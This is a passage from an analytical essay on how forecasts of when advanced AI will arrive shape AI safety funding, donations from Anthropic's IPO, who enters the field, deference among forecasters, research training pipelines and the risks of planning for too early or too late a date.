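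Timelines affect funding because building an organisation takes time, even with plenty of money. Suppose it takes six months to find a founder and another year to hire a team. If advanced AI is two years away, the organisation has six months at full strength. If it is ten years away, the same initial effort gives the organisation eight and a half years, or 17 times as long. This is also why Forethought advised funders to plan for dates closer to 2035. Funders can spend money faster on computing power and higher pay for existing staff, and Coefficient Giving now encourages the groups it funds to budget for both.

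Higher pay can attract people, but it is expensive. Berger wrote that some candidates for grantmaking jobs could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies. Coefficient Giving won't match that, though it was considering making its pay more competitive. When a nonprofit raises salaries to hire someone from another safety group, the field may gain nothing.

Funders can also save time by reviewing grants less. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. A commenter on the recruitment post thought an earlier grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight and wanted the funder to examine that mistake in public. If timelines are short, a few more bad grants may be acceptable in exchange for faster funding, unless they accelerate dangerous AI or damage the field's reputation.

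### Donations from AI company wealth

Much of the next wave of money may come from Anthropic. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report, describes nonprofits preparing for donations from the company's 5,300 employees, many of whom will become millionaires when they sell their shares. There are three main sources:

| Source | Size | Main limits |
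|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company | No published timetable for giving |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | About $23 billion in pledges and $53 billion in matching shares, at $95 a share | Many can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Seven cofounders' pledges of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at the offer price of $83 | Not legally binding; the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell |

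Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff, so a pledge of $100,000 in shares directs $400,000 or $200,000 to charity, respectively. This gives people who want to fund safety work another reason to join or stay, but if grantmakers and founders are scarcer than funding, some of these employees would do more good by leaving to take up one of those roles.

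Nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety. Employees are also interested in global health and animal welfare, and the founders haven't decided who will receive their donations. Stripe's Nan Ransohoff estimated in May that wealth from the leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in giving. If 5% of that went to AI safety, that would be about $1.9 billion a year, nearly twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. But Berger said "we have basically no idea" how his organisation would grow, because the donors are separate individuals (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The OpenAI Foundation, another large source, plans to spend at least $1 billion this year (The Next Web, 2026), though its work also includes research on diseases.

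If the shortest timelines are right, the money may also arrive too late. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and most employees can't give much before spring of that year. Many will probably use donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity but have no deadline for paying it out. Kumar Garg, who matches funders with scientific projects, told Pollard that spending philanthropic money well is hard.

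All of this depends on Anthropic's share price. TechCrunch valued the fund, the employees' pledges and the match at $156 billion when the shares traded at about $95. Two trading days later, at $87.64, the same shares were worth $144 billion. The $12 billion difference is about 12 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Fortune reported that by 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offer price, which would make the total nearly $200 billion.

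Owning AI shares complicates the choice between spending now and later. In the simple formula, an expected return of 25% seems to favour waiting unless the chance of AI arriving that year is above about 24%. But the shares are most likely to rise that fast when AI is advancing quickly, which is also when waiting is most dangerous. A donor could still argue for keeping the shares, since they would provide more money when the risk is most urgent. That works only if good projects can absorb the money before AI arrives, and even then the benefit may be limited, since in Cook and Corlouer's model ten times the starting money only about doubles the chance of success.

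Donors' financial interests can also conflict with the work they fund. A group that campaigns to slow AI development could reduce the value of the shares that fund its salaries, and the founders can withdraw their pledges, though donors may fund such work anyway. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally, but their foundation's giving may still depend on the stake's value.

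FTX's collapse showed how quickly a large donor can disappear. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare nonprofit, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. A safety group with 50 donors who all work at Anthropic would still depend on one company, so it has reason to raise some money elsewhere or keep enough cash in reserve to pay its staff if the share price falls.

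## How career choices feed back into forecasts and research

Forecasts influence who goes into AI safety. A few of the people who entered the field have helped found the companies that build advanced AI. People in the field also train newcomers and make many of the forecasts those newcomers read, so a belief about when advanced AI will arrive can spread through the field without any new evidence about AI.

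### Who joins the field

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people are interested in AI safety, and half expect AGI around 2032 and half around 2045. An early date makes the problem feel more urgent, so 20% of those who expect 2032 enter the field, but only 5% of those who expect 2045. The field gains 100 people who expect 2032 and 25 who expect 2045, so 80% of entrants expect the early date, though nobody has changed their mind. The average date among entrants is about four years earlier than among the original 1,000. Among the 875 people who stayed out, 46% expect 2032, close to the original 50%.

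This filter becomes a feedback loop if the next 1,000 people treat the entrants' view as expert opinion. If 60% of them now expect 2032, the next entrants will be 120 people who expect the early date and 20 who expect the late one, a split of 86% to 14%. At these entry rates, the entrants would be evenly split even if one person in five in the pool expected 2032.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* looked for this pattern in older predictions. People working on AGI gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers. According to the analysis, this gap is probably an upper limit on the bias, because AGI researchers might also have known more. The bias matters because the groups it affects make most of the predictions. Of 41 statements made since 2000, 29 came from AI or AGI researchers.

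A second filter affects which forecasts get published. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who each expect AI in a different decade of this century and each write a book about the year 2050. Only those who expect AI before 2050 have a reason to mention it. A reader who collected predictions from the books would find five, all for the first half of the century.

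More recent surveys show a similar gap. The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median date of 2033 for AGI, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 and its superforecasters (people with strong records on other questions) gave 2047, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole 17-year gap between the leaders and the experts, because the institute asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI existed, which could be well after AGI was first built. But the leaders' definition of AGI included physical jobs, which should have made their dates later.

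A group selected for its views can still be right. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says that the heads of AI companies are obviously selected for optimism about AI, but have also been among the most accurate about recent progress. Surveys of published AI researchers in 2016, 2019 and 2022 all gave median forecasts of around 2060, while people in AI safety seemed to be moving towards earlier dates. The researchers' median then fell to 2047 in 2023. If the safety community had been responding only to itself, those researchers would have had no reason to follow.

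The feedback loop would weaken if people who expect AGI later entered the field at higher rates, for example because more jobs suited long projects. Very early forecasts can also limit the loop, because someone who expects AGI in 2028 may think it is too late to train. Forecasters can correct for selection by asking people for their AGI forecasts when they first become interested in the field, then checking who joins.

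### Whose forecasts people adopt

Most newcomers don't have time to study forecasting, so they defer to people who have studied it. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests that many of the timelines people quote come from the same ten or so forecasters. Someone who hears the same date from 20 colleagues may then become far too confident in it.

Suppose three forecasters have studied the question separately and reached medians of 2030, 2040 and 2040, which average to between 2036 and 2037. Before publishing, the two with later dates each move halfway towards the first, to 2035. A newcomer who averages the published figures gets 2033. The first forecaster's opinion has two thirds of the weight in that average instead of one third, and the newcomer can't tell this from the published figures.

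Greenblatt tries to avoid such cascades by stating probabilities close to the ones he held before deferring to anyone. He says he can't fully separate his own views from other people's, because his come partly from talking to many people. When he does defer, his distribution widens slightly and its median moves later, though his probability of very early arrival also rises. People can therefore report their own view when others will combine it with further opinions, and use the adjusted forecast when they make a decision.

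His practice matters because many people defer to him. In October 2022, *Deference on AI timelines* surveyed 91 forum users about whose views they relied on most. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and the funder Holden Karnofsky came next. Cotra has since written that she defers heavily to Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, because they have more practical experience with the latest AI. Kokotajlo and Levin also rely on Greenblatt for part or most of their forecasts. Readers who consult Cotra, Kokotajlo and Levin may therefore think they have three independent opinions, although all three rely partly on Greenblatt.

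The 2022 survey probably understates deference. Anyone could answer it, and a commenter pointed out that people like to think they have worked things out themselves. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, four of the 17 experts thought people in the field didn't think independently enough, and one of them suspected that many defer without realising it. People can do this even when they listen to technical arguments, because they usually hear the arguments that convinced the speaker and not the ones against.

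Career advice can pass such beliefs on. An early reader of an 80,000 Hours article on software engineering questioned its claim that many experts "now" thought existing methods could lead to transformative AI, because "now" implied that opinion had shifted. Someone senior at Anthropic insisted on keeping the claim, and the writer kept it without a source. The writer later said that he had also talked to many other people in AI, that the surveys were imperfect, and that he probably should have added a footnote. The critic agreed that the claim was probably true. But students who read it couldn't have known that it rested largely on conversations with people in the field.

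Deferring to one source isn't always a mistake. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* remembered hearing from more than a dozen people in 2018 that AI was about to gain a particular ability. Few could explain why. The two or so whom the commenter questioned had heard it from friends, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. AI gained the ability about a year later. The reports were good evidence that Hassabis believed the forecast, but they weren't independent evidence about AI.

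The simplest remedy is for people to say whose forecast they are using. If someone says "I use Cotra's number," listeners know not to count it as a second, independent forecast. Groups could also have some of their forecasters write down estimates before talking to each other. People in AI safety may also make the opposite error, dismissing a critic such as Gary Marcus by habit or ignoring what historians of technology know.

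### Which research can train newcomers

A research area with many jobs soon has many people who can supervise beginners. The beginners publish papers, funders see progress and pay for more jobs, and the next group of students finds more supervisors. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies four main ways the field develops and spreads its ideas: career advice and online forums, forecasting, research papers, and prizes. If forecasts favour quick projects, all four can push newcomers towards them.

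In the 2025 workforce count, interpretability had 122 full-time equivalents and foundational work had 13. If one researcher in five can take on one newcomer a year, interpretability could train about 24 people a year and foundational work two or three. Losing one supervisor would then cut training places by about 4% in interpretability and by more than a third in foundational work. MIRI's move from research to policy is the kind of departure that could cause such a loss.

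But the field might have moved away from theory even if everyone had expected AGI in 2060. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, said that theory had been the best option when there were no highly capable general models to experiment on. Once such models existed, useful experiments became much easier. Another respondent, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, thought that purely theoretical projects hadn't worked well in the past and wouldn't in the future. If he is right, a shortage of supervisors for theoretical work does little harm.

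The loop can still be harmful if it makes a reasonable preference for experiments hard to reverse. Universities offer some protection, because a tenured professor can keep teaching an unpopular subject for decades. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that researchers worried about existential risk built their own institutions and escaped some of academia's faults, but may have lost some of its strengths. It adds that much of modern AI, including neural networks and reinforcement learning, began in academia. Fellowships can change direction much faster than universities, which helps when a new problem appears but makes it easier for subjects that progress slowly to be dropped when they go out of fashion.

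Funders could preserve expertise in a subject that progresses slowly by paying a few people to teach it for ten years, however forecasts change. The feedback loop could also end on its own if a popular method stopped working on new models, or if AI made theory much faster. Even if AI did speed up theory, someone would still have to know the subject well enough to ask it the right questions.

### Whether urgency speeds up AI

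Forecasts can also affect the date they predict. If investors, engineers and politicians believe AGI is near, they may give AI companies money, labor and political support. The companies then build it sooner, and the forecast looks accurate.

Sociologists have long studied such effects. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes many AI risk scenarios for leaving out Robert Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people act on a belief and so make it true. Nerlich (2017) describes how the sociology of expectations applies this idea to technology, where people who portray a future convincingly can prompt investments that help bring it about. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) applies the same research to AGI and treats investment, talent and legitimacy as the main links between a promise and its fulfilment.

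According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Moore's Law began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving. It then became the basis of industry plans, and every company knew it would fall behind if it missed the target. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". AGI forecasts can't coordinate companies as precisely, because there is no agreed measure of progress towards AGI, but investors can decide to buy more chips without one.

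Funding can also influence forecasts. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that changes in predicted dates often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies. That may be true of some company leaders, but Shane Legg, one of the paper's own examples, doesn't fit well. In about 2000 he predicted AGI in the late 2020s, and in 2011 he gave it a 50% chance by 2028. His date stayed much the same even though the money available for AI changed enormously.

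The founding of the leading AI companies is the most direct link to AI safety. Worries about safety played some part in the creation of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and five of the 17 experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the existence of these companies was probably bad. Daniel Filan compared their founding to people who fear climate change starting the three biggest oil companies. Another respondent thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT made politicians take an interest in AI. Other people might have founded similar companies a little later, so we can't tell from the experts' answers how much time the world lost.

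There is a good argument that ordinary safety staff have little effect on the pace of progress. Greenblatt thinks computing power for experiments is one of the main causes of better algorithms, and perhaps the most important. AI companies have increased this computing power faster than their staff, and extra staff help less because research is hard to divide among more people.

To test this argument with a rough calculation, suppose research speed is proportional to staff to the power of 0.3 times computing power to the power of 0.7 (invented figures), and that AGI is two years away at the current speed. If urgency leads 100 more researchers to join a company that has 1,000, and they all work on making AI more capable, AGI arrives about three weeks sooner. If urgency instead helps the company double its computing power, AGI arrives about nine months sooner. Adding 100 safety researchers would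 have less effect than adding 100 capabilities researchers, since most safety work isn't meant to make AI more capable.

This is reassuring for someone considering a safety job, but less so for someone whose public forecasts help companies raise money. The same forecasts can also slow AI down if they alarm voters and governments pass restrictive laws. The loop could also stop if chips or electricity run short, or if investors lose patience when the promised AI fails to appear.

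### If AI comes later than people planned for

People who gave up training may find years later that some jobs still require it, though the skills they learned at work may have made up for some of the loss.

The field as a whole could lose foundational research. Suppose researchers discover in 2035 that AI companies have moved to a design that current methods don't work on, and they want 100 people working on theory. If the number of theorists can double every five years, a group of 13 would need about 15 years to reach 100. If half of the 13 had already left, it would take about 20 years. Money could shorten the wait only if experienced people from other fields were willing to move.

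Burnout is another risk. Someone who works 50% more hours for two years gains at most one extra year of work. If they then need a year off to recover, they have done no more after three years than a colleague who kept to normal hours, and if they leave the field, they will soon have done less. Overworking is a bet that advanced AI will arrive soon. Ord thinks everyone is in a race against AI but nobody knows whether it is a sprint or a marathon.

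A missed date can also damage the credibility of people who never predicted it. One critic of *AI 2027* feared that the public would dismiss the subject if 2027 passed without the predicted events, and thought a scenario set in 2028–2030 would have stayed relevant longer. A co-author of the scenario replied that the draft was nearly finished when Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028, and that changing it would have taken a lot of work. Someone else argued that it is prudent to warn people about a serious risk that might come early, even if it probably won't.

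Both concerns are reasonable, and careful wording can largely address them. Ord suggests telling officials that leading forecasters can't rule out advanced AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Nobody could call that statement wrong on 1 January 2028. But it is harder to turn into a headline, and the critic doubted that friends would find such ranges useful.

### If AI comes sooner than people planned for

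If AI takes over most research sooner than expected, someone who planned for 2040 may be only halfway through a doctorate, and a new institute may have an office and a director but no results. A half-trained researcher can still help, and an institute can lend its staff to more urgent work, but the most valuable part of a long plan usually comes at the end.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* sets out a common argument for preparing early, that being unprepared for AGI would do far more harm than preparing too soon. It also warns that people can use this argument to justify almost any precaution. Everyone will see the damage if governments prepare badly for AI in 2030, but nobody can count the useful research that may never happen because of clumsy rules passed too early. Similarly, a student can easily see the two years a degree would take, but nobody sees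 the theory the student would have developed in 2038 with that degree.

### Which losses people can reverse

People should compare losses after allowing for any chance to recover them. Suppose someone who plans for late arrival loses 10 units of impact if AI comes early, and someone who plans for early arrival loses 10 if it comes late. Planning for early arrival then makes sense only if they think it is more than 50% likely. But if AI comes late, someone who planned for early arrival may have time to go back to university and recover 8 of the 10 units. That would reduce their loss to 2, and planning for early arrival would make sense if they thought it was more than about 17% likely.

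This argument is strong for an individual student whose university will take them back, but weaker for the field. A student can return to agent foundations in 2032 only if some of its teachers haven't also left for urgent work. Keeping a small group in each slow subject can preserve that option, even while most people plan for advanced AI to arrive early.

Many people recover from burnout, but some never return to the same work. Lost credibility is hard to repair because it depends on what other people remember. If AI arrives early and people lose control of it, they may have no chance to finish their preparations. Someone who wants to avoid irreversible losses therefore has competing reasons to do urgent work now and to keep research going in subjects that progress slowly.

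### What happened when dates passed or moved

Xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients, gives some idea of what happens when a technology falls short of its promise. Researchers had hoped that animals would provide a convenient supply of organs, but the work ran into serious biological obstacles. In one of the interviews for *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003), a kidney surgery researcher agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that many people had become depressed and left.

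People then put their hopes in stem cells. The same researcher expected these to face fewer obstacles, because putting a pig's kidney into a person was unnatural. A biotechnology researcher thought they would hit the same "brick walls". So the biotechnology researcher had learned to distrust early promises in general, while the first researcher had decided only that the promise of pig organs was a bad one. Some of the earlier work carried over into basic immunology research, so the people who had trained in it hadn't wasted all their effort.

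These were only a few interviews, and the comparison with AI safety is imperfect. Many of the promises came from people trying to raise money for their own research, whereas safety researchers often forecast something they hope to prevent or delay. But Brown and Michael also found that failed expectations had damaged the reputations of whole professions, which would be a danger for AI safety too.

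There is little sign that AI forecasters became more careful after earlier predictions missed their dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites an analysis of 95 predictions, which found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past forecasts that had already failed. Some individuals did change their minds, including Moravec about his date and Ord about writing another book.

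The clearest recent test came in late 2025, when Kokotajlo moved his forecast later and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said AGI was still a decade away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* considers Kokotajlo's change from about 2027 to about 2030 fairly unimportant for policymakers, since both dates are far earlier than most forecasts made five years before.

If the median arrival date for AGI moves from two years away to five, and the chance of arrival is the same every year until it happens, a student's chance of finishing a two-year degree before AGI rises from 50% to about 76%. Someone who had rejected a master's degree because of Kokotajlo's forecast had good reason to reconsider.

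Organisations showed no obvious sign of slowing down. 80,000 Hours kept its focus on AGI, and MATS and Coefficient Giving both kept expanding. This doesn't prove they ignored the later forecasts, because they had made some of these plans beforehand, AI products kept improving, and by April 2026 Kokotajlo's dates were moving earlier again. A few months is also too short for a funder to close a programme or for many people to leave a job and start a degree. Individuals may have relaxed their plans without any public record.

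A longer delay would be a better test, especially if people said in advance what would make them change course. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that governments choose observable signs, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help. But it advises against responding automatically, because AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically. A commenter wanted a similar commitment from 80,000 Hours, but individuals can make one more easily than organisations. A student who takes leave from university in 2026 could write down what they expect AI to be able to do by the end of 2028. If AI falls well short, they could apply to return while the university will still take them.
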